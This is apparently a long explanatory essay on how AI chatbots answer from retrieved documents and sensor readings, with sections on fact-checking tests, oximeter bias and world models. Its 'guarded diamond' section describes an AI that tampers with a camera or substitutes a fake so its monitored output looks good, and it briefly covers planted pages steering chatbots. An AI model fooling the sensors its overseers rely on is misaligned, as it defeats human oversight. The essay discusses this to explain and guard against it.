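*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the AI benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes the most recent test. Researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test. But the same chatbot could answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, in the same confident tone. For example, several gave 2025 on some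 days and 2022 on others as the year England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

### Outdated pages

The most common mistake in these examples is presenting an old fact as a current one. Old pages stay online and can match a question just as well as new ones. In the Full Fact test, several chatbots said that asylum seekers in the UK receive £8.86 a week, but the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Many pages that were accurate when written still give the old rate.

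An answer can also be wrong because a figure used to calculate it covers the wrong dates. When Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once replied 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the running total included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer did too. A reader who checked only that both figures were genuine would have missed the mistake.

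The wording of a question can affect how likely a chatbot is to use documents from the wrong period. ChatEurope's team found that its chatbot did best when users named a topic, a place and a period, and was more likely to use articles from the wrong period when questions were more general. Users can reduce the risk by putting a date in the question and checking the date on the cited page. For law, they also need to check whether anything has replaced the document, because a ruling's date doesn't show whether it is still good law.

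### Too little evidence

When no document in the collection answers the question, an assistant should say so, but assistants seldom do. Across all the questions in the EBU and BBC study, assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 times, about 0.5 per cent, down from 3 per cent in the BBC's first round.

When none of the retrieved passages contains the answer, a model can still answer from its parameters and sometimes be right. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8 per cent of such questions correctly, whereas a system limited to copying from the passages would have scored zero. But nearly nine in ten of its answers to these questions were wrong, and the reader can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones if they cite the irrelevant passages.

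ChatEurope reports a similar limit from 16 months of use and nearly 89,700 messages. Its approach works when the articles contain the answer, but many users want advice on their own situation, which news articles can't provide. This is the team's own assessment, and its report gives no error rate.

### When the passage and the model disagree

A retrieved passage may contradict what the model learned in training. The model should then use the passage if the world has changed and disregard it if it is wrong. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek told Full Fact that Keir Starmer was still the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. It most likely relied on its training and either did not search or did not use what it found.

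Magesh and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which Ask Practical Law AI said that the undue burden standard still applied to abortion. It cited three articles that discussed how the Supreme Court had overturned the standard, including one that mentioned this in its title. The system had found the right documents but contradicted them. The model's training text probably contained far more writing from the three decades when the standard was in force than from the period after. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training over a retrieved passage when the training text mostly supports a different rule.

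ChatEurope's team had to guard against the same problem, and says that connecting the model to the articles was easier than getting it to rely on them instead of its general knowledge. But a model that always trusted the retrieved passage would make other mistakes. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact. General knowledge about the programme would have helped it disregard the segment.

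Whether a model should trust a retrieved document over its training depends on how easily the fact could have changed since then. A dated page from last week is better evidence than training about who holds an office, but a web page that gives a new boiling point for water is probably wrong.

A developer can test which source a system follows by editing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes. The Othello experiments used the same logic when researchers altered the model's representation of the board. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the document collection could update their system's answers. A user can run a similar test by asking the question again with search switched off. If the answer and its confidence stay the same, the documents may have contributed little more than links.

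### Planted pages

Anyone who wants to influence a chatbot's answers can publish pages for it to find. This should work best on subjects that few others have written about, because a search then returns little else. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported that planted or partisan material was reaching chatbots' source lists. However, a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, since a chatbot may cite a false story to correct it.

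Tests of what the assistants say are more encouraging. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Chatbots appear to have done much better than in 2025, when NewsGuard reported a 35 per cent error rate, but the two tests used different questions, so they don't establish a trend.

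How a user phrases a question may also affect the answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a test that puts each doubtful claim to an assistant twice, once as a fact-checker and once as someone who already believes it, and then rates the credibility of the sources the assistant cites. The paper cites earlier evidence that AI systems accept misinformation more readily when the user asks as if it were true. The legal tools did not show this weakness and were most accurate on questions with a false premise, although Magesh and colleagues gave them credit there for reporting that they had found no relevant source. A neutral question is still safer and takes no extra effort.

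### Five reports or one report five times

Several sources that agree can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false. One such report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, and five independent reports multiply them by 3⁵, or 243.

If four of the reports are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether the first was right or wrong. All five together then multiply the odds by 3. For a claim that starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, the difference is large:

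| Origin of the five pages | Odds multiplied by | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 243 | 96% |
| Two independent reports and three copies | 9 | 50% |
| One report and four copies | 3 | 25% |
| One planted page and four copies | 1 | 10% |

The planted page adds nothing because its author would have published it whether or not the claim was true.

Retrieval can make the problem worse because copies have nearly identical embeddings. If one scores well, they all do, and they can fill the list of results. Suppose the top six chunks are five copies of a false report and one correction, all with the same score. The original formula gives each a weight of one-sixth, so if the model's answer always matches the chunk it is given, the false answer gets a probability of 83 per cent. Removing duplicates first would reduce that to 50 per cent. A model given all six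 chunks together can detect that five share an origin, but the method doesn't ensure that it will.

Copies are common in news because many outlets publish the same agency story. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists wrong attribution of such syndicated content as a separate type of error. Assistants also draw on few outlets. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that the think tank IPPR analysed more than 2,500 links that four AI tools gave in answer to 100 news queries. On average, 34 per cent of each tool's links to news outlets went to a single outlet, and two links to the same outlet may lead to the work of one reporter.

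To count the original sources, a reader has to trace each page back to whoever saw or measured the thing. Identical phrases, the same unusually precise figure or the same spelling mistake on several pages suggest copying. Sometimes a reader can't trace a claim all the way back. Gemini's answer about Musk cited a Wikipedia page for one claim, and that page attributed it to "some media outlets" and referred to an article behind a paywall.

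Even reports by different journalists may not be fully independent. If all five journalists called the same ministry, their reports share its errors. So 243 is the most that five such reports could justify, and real reports usually justify less.

### What perfect retrieval would provide

If a system found every relevant document, read it correctly, cited it accurately and counted copies only once, its answers would be well-sourced testimony. They would meet the standard of Floridi and colleagues, because an ideally informed reader could draw every claim from the documents, but they would still be false wherever the documents were false.

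The system would also miss whatever all writing leaves out, and its answers could not reflect a change until somebody wrote about it. If workers close the footbridge at 8:10 and the operator posts a notice at 9:00, even a perfect system would tell a traveller at 8:30 that the bridge is open. A sensor on the gate would avoid that delay, although weighing its reading against a conflicting document is a separate problem.

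Good sourcing makes testimony easier to judge. Hume's test is to check a witness's past record, but a reader can't do this for an answer from a model's parameters because the witnesses are unknown. With an accurate citation, the reader can see who made the claim, when they made it, and whether they were in a position to know.

Some documents create facts as well as report them. A court's ruling makes law, and a contract creates the duties it lists. The text of a contract is therefore the best evidence of what it requires. When someone asks about those requirements, a system that finds the version in force and quotes it correctly has answered most of the question.

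## Answering from sensor readings

A language model can't take in the voltage from a sensor on the footbridge gate, so a program must first convert the reading into a form the model can process. Each form leaves something out, and the reading itself can be wrong.

### How a reading reaches the model

Here are four ways to pass on the wristband record from the sleep example:

| Form | What the model receives | Keeps | Loses |
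|---|---|---|---|
| Number from a tool | "Asleep: 7 h 25 min" | An exact figure | The signal behind the figure |
| Text | A list of movement readings for each minute | Every value in the list | Space in the context window |
| Plot | A picture of movement through the night | The overall shape and any visible gaps | Exact values and brief events |
| Embedding | A list of numbers from an encoder | Patterns the encoder learned to pick up | Values a person can read and check |

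The simplest way for a model to answer from sensor readings is to use a tool. The model requests last night's sleep figure from the wristband's software and copies it into its answer. But it gets only what the software's designers decided to calculate, so it can't detect that the figure includes half an hour of lying awake. Some assistants can write a small program to analyse the stored readings, which gives them more choice over what to calculate.

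Text keeps more detail than a plot but takes up far more room. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) describes wristband data with 26 measures for each of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 37,440 numbers. As text, a day of this data takes more than 200,000 tokens, so a context window of a million tokens would hold less than five days. On a plot 720 pixels wide, each pixel covers two minutes of the day, and the model has to estimate values from the height of a line.

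The last route uses an encoder, a network trained on raw or lightly processed signals. *Sensor2Text* (2024) describes an early version in which the encoder combines several sensors' signals into one embedding, which a language model receives along with the user's question. The encoder can pick up patterns that are lost in a summary figure. However, neither the user nor the language model can read a specific value from the embedding, such as a heart rate of 62 at midnight.

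### Models trained on wearable data

*Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) argues that large models trained on many people's readings should replace the separate programs that developers now write for each task. Google has built two of the largest such models.

To train SensorLM, Zhang and colleagues used 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people who wore Fitbit or Pixel watches. Heart-rate records don't come with captions, as many photographs on the web do, so they used a program to generate captions from the data. Some captions gave averages, some described trends and spikes, and others named logged activities, sleep periods or moods, as in "Observed Outdoor Bike activity from minute 550 to 561".

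One part of the training teaches the encoder to match each day's readings to the right caption. The model scores each caption in a batch against the readings and converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula that retrieval programs use to weight chunks. The penalty is −log p, as in next-token prediction, where p is the probability of the right caption. If the right caption scores 2 and the only other caption scores 0, p is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. After training, SensorLM can classify a new day's readings by comparing their embedding with the embeddings of phrases like "running" or "skiing".

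Zhang and colleagues tested SensorLM on 20 activities without giving it further examples. They measured AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a case of an activity above a case of something else, so guessing gives 0.5. SensorLM scored 0.84, while Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3, which received the readings as a table, scored 0.51 and 0.50. Newer language models may do better, especially if they can run code on the table.

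An AUROC of 0.84 overstates how useful SensorLM is to someone who wants one answer. Averaged across the activities, it picked the right one of the 20 only 31 per cent of the time. Its performance also depended heavily on the captions used in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on captions with averages or only on captions with trends, it named activities no better than guessing. To do better, it needed some signals that people or their watches had labelled with an activity, such as "skiing".

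SensorFM is its successor in scale. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained it on two billion hours of readings from five million people. They also give the total as more than a trillion minutes, which would be about eight times as much. SensorFM learns by reconstructing parts of the record that the researchers hid, so it needs no captions. The researchers then trained simple probes on its embeddings for 35 tasks, such as predicting high blood pressure, depression or poor sleep, and tested them on a separate group of 13,985 people.

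SensorFM beat models built on hand-chosen summaries of the same signals in 34 of the 35 tasks. But it beat models given only basic facts such as age and sex, with no sensor data, in 24 of 30 tasks, so in the other six the watch added nothing measurable. Many of the correct answers used to score the models were people's own reports of a diagnosis or their replies to a questionnaire, so the accuracy figures depend partly on testimony.

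The researchers also used SensorFM as a tool for a language model. Gemini 3 Flash wrote health summaries for 31 people under three conditions. In the first, it had only their basic facts and daily watch figures. In the second, it also had SensorFM's predictions, and in the third, it had the people's actual diagnoses and test results instead of the predictions. Four clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which condition each came from. They preferred summaries written with SensorFM's predictions to those written with only basic facts and watch figures. Their ratings showed no significant difference between summaries written with the predictions and those written with the actual results.

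That last finding is weak evidence that the summaries were accurate, because the clinicians rated only whether a summary was relevant, personal, justified, suited to the context and free of harm. A summary based on a wrong prediction can still read well. Narayanswamy and colleagues say the predictions are for screening and do not replace a diagnosis.

### Checks before relying on a reading

An assistant answering from sensor readings should first find out what the instrument physically measures. The watches in the SensorFM study have five main sensors, which respond to light, movement, air pressure, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance. Software calculates everything else. When a watch reports 50 minutes of deep sleep, for example, software has inferred the sleep stage from movement and heartbeat. An assistant that presents the figure as a measurement overstates how reliable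 it is.

The conversion from signal to quantity can also become less accurate over time, which engineers call drift. Suppose a gas detector reads 0 in clean air when new, and its alarm sounds at 10. Two years later it reads 3 in clean air, so the alarm sounds when the true level is only 7. Another detector may have lost sensitivity and read 7 when the true level is 10, so its alarm doesn't sound during a leak. The readings can look normal in both cases. A technician finds the fault by exposing the detector to a known amount of gas, so it is useful to have the date of the last such test with the reading.

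A sensor that has failed outright can be just as hard to spot. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine a weather assistant whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", which is also what a working gauge shows on a calm day. Once the assistant learns that the gauge has jammed, it should estimate the wind from its other measurements instead. A user can check a suspicious reading against another weather station nearby.

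Missing data can distort a total, and filling it in can hide the gap. Narayanswamy and colleagues removed an hour from people's daily records and had SensorFM fill it in, after which the estimated step counts were 99.7 per cent accurate. This is useful for a weekly average, but the filled hour shows only what probably happened. If someone collapsed during it, the estimate would probably show an ordinary hour. Gaps also aren't always random. These watches estimate blood oxygen only while the wearer is still, so a restless night leaves fewer readings.

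A detector's reading also depends on where it is placed. Natural gas rises and propane sinks, so a detector near the ceiling may catch a natural gas leak but miss a propane leak. Someone who asks "Is there gas in the kitchen?" wants to know about the whole room, but the detector measures only the air that reaches it.

The last check is on the inference from the signal to the claim. "The detector's alarm sounded at 14:05" is a fact about the detector, while "the boiler is leaking" is an inference from it. The reliability of that inference depends on more than the quality of the detector.

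### How often an alarm means a leak

Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe cases, and that 1 per cent of the kitchens it checks have a leak. Here is what to expect from 10,000 checks:

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms come from a leak, or about 16 per cent. Safe kitchens are so much more common that 5 per cent of them outnumber nearly all the leaking ones. In general:

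P(leak | alarm) = P(alarm | leak) × P(leak) / P(alarm)

An assistant that responds to the alarm with "You have a gas leak" is therefore wrong five times out of six, even though the sensor works as specified. "There may be a leak, so leave and call the gas company" is still the right advice, because missing a real leak could be fatal. Silence is much more informative than an alarm, since only about one in 1,900 silent checks misses a leak.

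The detector can't supply the 1 per cent figure, which usually comes from repair records or insurance claims. Changing that figure affects the answer more than most improvements to the detector would. With the same detector, an alarm means a leak about 2 per cent of the time if one kitchen in 1,000 has a leak, and 68 per cent of the time if one in ten does. The records can also be incomplete. If the repair company hears about only half of all leaks, the true rate is 2 per cent and an alarm means a leak 28 per cent of the time.

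A second detector helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. An alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 19, which is 95 divided by 5. Two independent alarms multiply the odds by 361 and raise the chance of a leak to 78 per cent. If both detectors also respond to fumes from oven cleaner, the second alarm may add very little, just as a copied news report adds little to the original.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

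A pulse oximeter's error rates depend on who is being measured, unlike the leak detector's, which were the same in every kitchen. The device shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate how much of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the device converts the ratio of the two absorptions into a percentage. Manufacturers calibrate this conversion on volunteers. Doctors can get a more reliable figure by analysing blood taken from an artery.

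In 2020 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood tests. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, gives the main result. Among patients whose oximeter showed a tolerable 92 to 96 per cent, the blood test found a dangerously low level, below 88 per cent, in 11.7 per cent of Black patients and 3.6 per cent of white patients. The oximeter was about three times as likely to miss low oxygen in a Black patient as in a white patient.

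*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs in which skin pigment made the red-light measurement less sensitive to changes in oxygen. When the oxygen level fell, the reading fell too little. This error is harder to correct than a constant loss of light absorbed by the pigment would be. It fits the pattern in patients, where the overestimate grows as oxygen declines.

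Doctors can't subtract a fixed amount for each patient, either. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found that readings for Black patients were less consistent as well as too high. When a patient's oximeter had recently agreed with a blood test, a later normal reading was fairly reassuring if the patient was white, but less so if the patient was Black.

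Much of this research used race as a stand-in for skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour directly with an optical instrument. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood tests taken at the same time.

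On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. But the NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94 or below. When the blood test showed 92 per cent or less, the oximeter still read above 94 in 7.6 to 62.2 per cent of cases with darker skin and 1.2 to 26.9 per cent with lighter skin, depending on the model. The small average difference had a large effect because most low blood-test results, 796 of 891, were between 88 and 92 per cent, where a slight overestimate can lift a reading above 94. The patients tested were on ventilators, so the rates for people at home may differ.

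The same error can carry over into other diagnoses. In a sleep test, doctors often count a pause in breathing only if blood oxygen drops by at least 4 points. If an oximeter registers four-fifths of the true drop, a fall of 4.5 points appears as 3.6 and the pause doesn't count. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that in two large groups, the share of breathing events that met the 4-point rule was 21 and 20 per cent lower in Black participants than in white ones. Scoring the events by changes in heart rate showed no comparable difference. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was also associated with later heart disease or death, while the oxygen score was not, which suggests that the oxygen score missed events that mattered.

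It is harder to show how many patients the error has harmed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that low oxygen probably goes unnoticed more often in Black patients, but finds only suggestive evidence that they receive worse treatment as a result.

Regulators have moved slowly. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* notes that the first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin colours, but did not require it. According to Sleep Review, researchers searched the FDA's summaries of the devices it had cleared and found that only 25 per cent of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have run such tests without mentioning them, but buyers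 could not have known that from the summaries.

The FDA warned the public about the problem in 2021. In January 2025 it published stricter draft advice, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The FDA wants manufacturers to test more people, measure their skin tone with an instrument as well as a colour chart, and label devices that perform comparably across skin tones. The advice is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the coming year.

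Some newer devices may be better. Philips (2026) says the accuracy of its latest clip sensor varies by less than 0.5 per cent between light and dark skin, although this is the company's own account of its tests.

The draft doesn't cover wellness products, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. In January 2026 the FDA indicated that watches that estimate blood oxygen may count as wellness products if they relate the figure to something like sleep or exercise, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. The manufacturer still has to validate the figure, but it is unclear how. The personal readings an AI assistant receives probably come from such watches.

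An oximeter reading thus depends on people's decisions about which light to use, whose fingers to calibrate on and where to set the cut-off. If a tool returns only "SpO₂: 95", the model has no information about those decisions. It could give a better answer if the record also named the device and the groups its makers tested it on.

### The guarded diamond

An oximeter's errors on dark skin are unintended. A harder problem arises when a system can affect the sensor that people use to judge it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center describe an extreme case in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

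They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. People watch predicted videos and mark the ones in which the diamond seems safe. The system then searches for a plan whose predicted video people would approve of.

Some plans stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The videos look the same, so people approve of both kinds of plan. The search therefore selects plans that produce a good video, whether or not they protect the diamond. A person can exploit a sensor in the same way, for example by fastening a step counter to a dog to get a discount from an insurer.

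Christiano and colleagues recommend extra, independent sensors as a precaution, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all of them. The researchers would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there, since a model that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must in some sense represent the tampering.

It is hard to train the system to answer truthfully, because people can mark its answers only in cases they understand, where the video shows what really happened. In those cases, a system that reports what it has worked out about the diamond gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so both get full marks. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and then the system that predicts the person's conclusion says the diamond is safe.

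Friedl and colleagues have since formalised this problem. They call a fact latent if the people asking about it can't observe it, such as whether the diamond is still there when the camera image has been faked. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The result is narrower than their paper's title suggests, because such training could still happen to produce an honest system, and the theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal activations, as probes do.

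Today's wristbands and gas detectors don't face the risk described in the vault thought experiment, but it does suggest a precaution. If developers train or reward a system on one sensor's readings, they should check the results with another sensor that wasn't used in training. Otherwise, a good score may mean only that the system has learned to produce good readings.

### What readings can and cannot establish

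Sensors are most useful for particular physical facts about the present, such as whether a gate is shut, how warm a fridge is or how fast a heart is beating. A reading can be only seconds old, and if the sensor passes the checks above, the reading is generally better evidence of such a fact than any document.

Causes are harder to establish from sensor readings. A heart rate of 120 could come from climbing stairs, a fever or a fright. A step count and a skin temperature would narrow the possibilities, but choosing among the rest takes knowledge of how hearts respond to exercise and illness, which a model mostly gets from text. Even a strong correlation in data from millions of wristbands may not show which of two things caused the other.

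A sensor also has no record of anything before someone installed it, and may keep little of what it measures afterwards. To save battery and storage, the watches in the SensorFM study retain one-minute summaries and discard the raw signal, so a doctor can't later examine the timing of individual heartbeats on a particular night. The traveller would need the operator's files or a local newspaper to find out about the bridge's closures ten years ago.

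Sensor readings reveal least about what an event meant to the person. SensorLM's captions could include a mood such as "frustrated" only because the wearer had logged it. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) examines whether a few words from the wearer, typically three, carry information about their health alongside the sensor data. A sleep laboratory can show that someone lay awake from 3:00 to 3:30, but the technician would have to ask them what they were worried about.

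## Training a system on observation instead of text

Language models usually receive sensor readings after learning most of what they know from text. Some researchers want systems to learn mainly from observation instead, either by watching video or by acting and seeing what happens. Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of learning from video. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own company and considers large language models a dead end.

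### A four-year-old's eyes and the largest text collections

LeCun often supports his view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

One of the largest text collections, at 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, comes to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. One person would need thousands of lifetimes to read it. By this count, a small child has already received about as much data through the eyes as a language model receives from nearly all its training text.

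The child's total depends heavily on the assumed rate. In early 2024 LeCun used 20 megabytes a second, which makes the total ten times larger. But the main objection is that bytes don't measure knowledge, because each moment of video looks almost exactly like the one before. At the lower rate, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as a billion words of text, and learns very little from it.

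LeCun replies that a learner needs redundancy. Perfectly compressed data looks random, so it contains no patterns to learn, whereas a learner can find from the repetition in video that objects persist and that unsupported things fall. That is a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't justify the comparison by byte count. A learner gets much more from the first thousand falling objects than from the next million, and a byte count weights them all equally.

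Children born blind also complicate the argument. They receive none of this visual data, and hearing and touch supply far fewer bytes, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. Either much less sensory data is enough, or language makes up for much of what is missing.

### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from part of a real child's experience. The child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used transcripts of what people said to the child and 61 hours of video, less than half a per cent of LeCun's 16,000 hours.

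The model learned to match each utterance with the video frames recorded at the same time, much as SensorLM learned to match captions with wristband data. The researchers then gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored 67 per cent on the same test. The first model's accuracy fell to about 35 per cent on pictures of objects against a plain background, which looked quite different from the child's home.

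The study shows that a model can connect some words to things after very little observation, without any built-in knowledge of language. This is a modest form of symbol grounding, since the model could pick out a ball. But half of its training data was speech, and it learned only a few dozen words, mostly names of objects. So the result supports combining observation with language more than replacing one with the other.

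### Joint-embedding prediction

A model that learns from video alone needs something to predict. One option is to predict the missing part of the picture pixel by pixel, but much of any scene is unpredictable, such as the position of each leaf when wind moves a tree. Training that penalises every wrong pixel makes the model use much of its capacity on these unpredictable details.

In joint-embedding prediction, the method LeCun favours, the model predicts an embedding of the missing part instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how this works in a model they built at Meta. A program hides patches of a video clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into embeddings, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the embeddings of the hidden ones. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the targets:

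penalty = sum of |predicted value − target value|

If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) for a hidden patch and the target is (0.3, 0.7), the penalty is 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3. The embedding can leave out the exact positions of the leaves, so the model does not have to predict them.

If the encoder gave every patch the same embedding, every prediction would be perfect but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the copy of the encoder that supplies the targets changes only slowly, as a running average of the encoder's earlier parameters, and training does not adjust the targets to fit the predictions.

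*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. Relevance depends on the task, however. A hairline crack makes no difference to a robot that has to move a cup, but it matters to someone who asks whether the cup will leak. If the encoder has discarded the information about the crack, no later step can recover it.

### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

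Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, without any text. People still influenced the training data. Much of the video came from YouTube, including tutorials, and for the largest source the researchers selected scenes that resembled those in existing collections of human actions. This selection improved a smaller test model's average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

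The model had not learned from watching video how its own actions would change what happened next, so the researchers trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the gripper's position and movements. They left the encoder unchanged. The videos included failed attempts, and the training data did not identify which attempts had succeeded.

To move an object, the robot receives a picture of the desired result. The program tries out hundreds of possible movements in the model and scores each one:

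cost = |predicted embedding after the movement − embedding of the goal picture|

It generates new candidates close to the best ones and repeats this ten times. The robot makes the resulting movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements, after training Octo further on the same collection of robot videos. Each figure below averages results from the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

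| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Predicting embeddings was also much faster than predicting pixels. Planning one movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a system based on Cosmos, a model that generates video. The Cosmos system never completed the pick-and-place tasks.

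These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the tasks were simple and each was tried only twenty times. For pick-and-place, the researchers had to supply pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move.

The results also weaken the byte argument. V-JEPA 2 trained on about sixty times as many hours of video as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, yet a four-year-old can pick up a box far more reliably. The child has spent those years reaching for, dropping and chewing things, while a video shows only the outcome of what somebody else did.

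H-JEPA, a later design, addresses the need for intermediate pictures. LeCun and four co-authors presented it in October 2026, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). It stacks several predictors, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its predictions serve as intermediate goals for the next level down. This could reduce the errors that build up when one predictor plans many short steps in a row.

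A system trained on video still needs a language model to answer questions in words. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned from video alone, to a language model. The combined system achieved leading scores for a model of its size on several video question-answering tests, but its ability to understand the questions and phrase the answers came from text.

### Weather forecasts from raw observations

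Training on observations has succeeded more clearly in weather forecasting. A conventional forecast first combines measurements with a physical model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer then uses physical equations to calculate how that state will change. In *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025), Anna Allen and colleagues replaced the whole process with a learned system called Aardvark Weather.

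Aardvark takes readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons. One network turns them into a map of the current atmosphere, a second predicts the weather over the following days, and a third produces local forecasts of temperature and wind. Aardvark beat the main American global forecasting system on many measures while using about a tenth of the usual input data. Once trained, it produced a forecast in about a second on four graphics processors. Its map was coarser than those of conventional systems, and it generally did not beat the leading European forecast.

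Aardvark runs without physical equations, but they helped produce the data it learned from. Its training targets came largely from a reconstruction of past weather that scientists had made by combining measurements with a physical model.

Weather also suits this approach unusually well. Instruments around the world measure the same quantities every day, so forecasters can check each prediction against later readings. Few other subjects have decades of records that allow this.

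### Right orbits, wrong forces

A system can predict observations accurately without learning what produces them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of orbits in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The law also explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

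The researchers simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, using a small share of the correct values. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance.

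The model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers ran its predictions for five groups of solar systems through a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different law for each group, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law, so the task was possible.

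The orbit model had learned enough for its training task and little more, like the taxi models that gave good directions from a wrong map. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned an Othello model to output the board. It often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. This qualifies the earlier Othello results, since a probe may be able to read the board from a model that does not rely on the full board when it learns something new.

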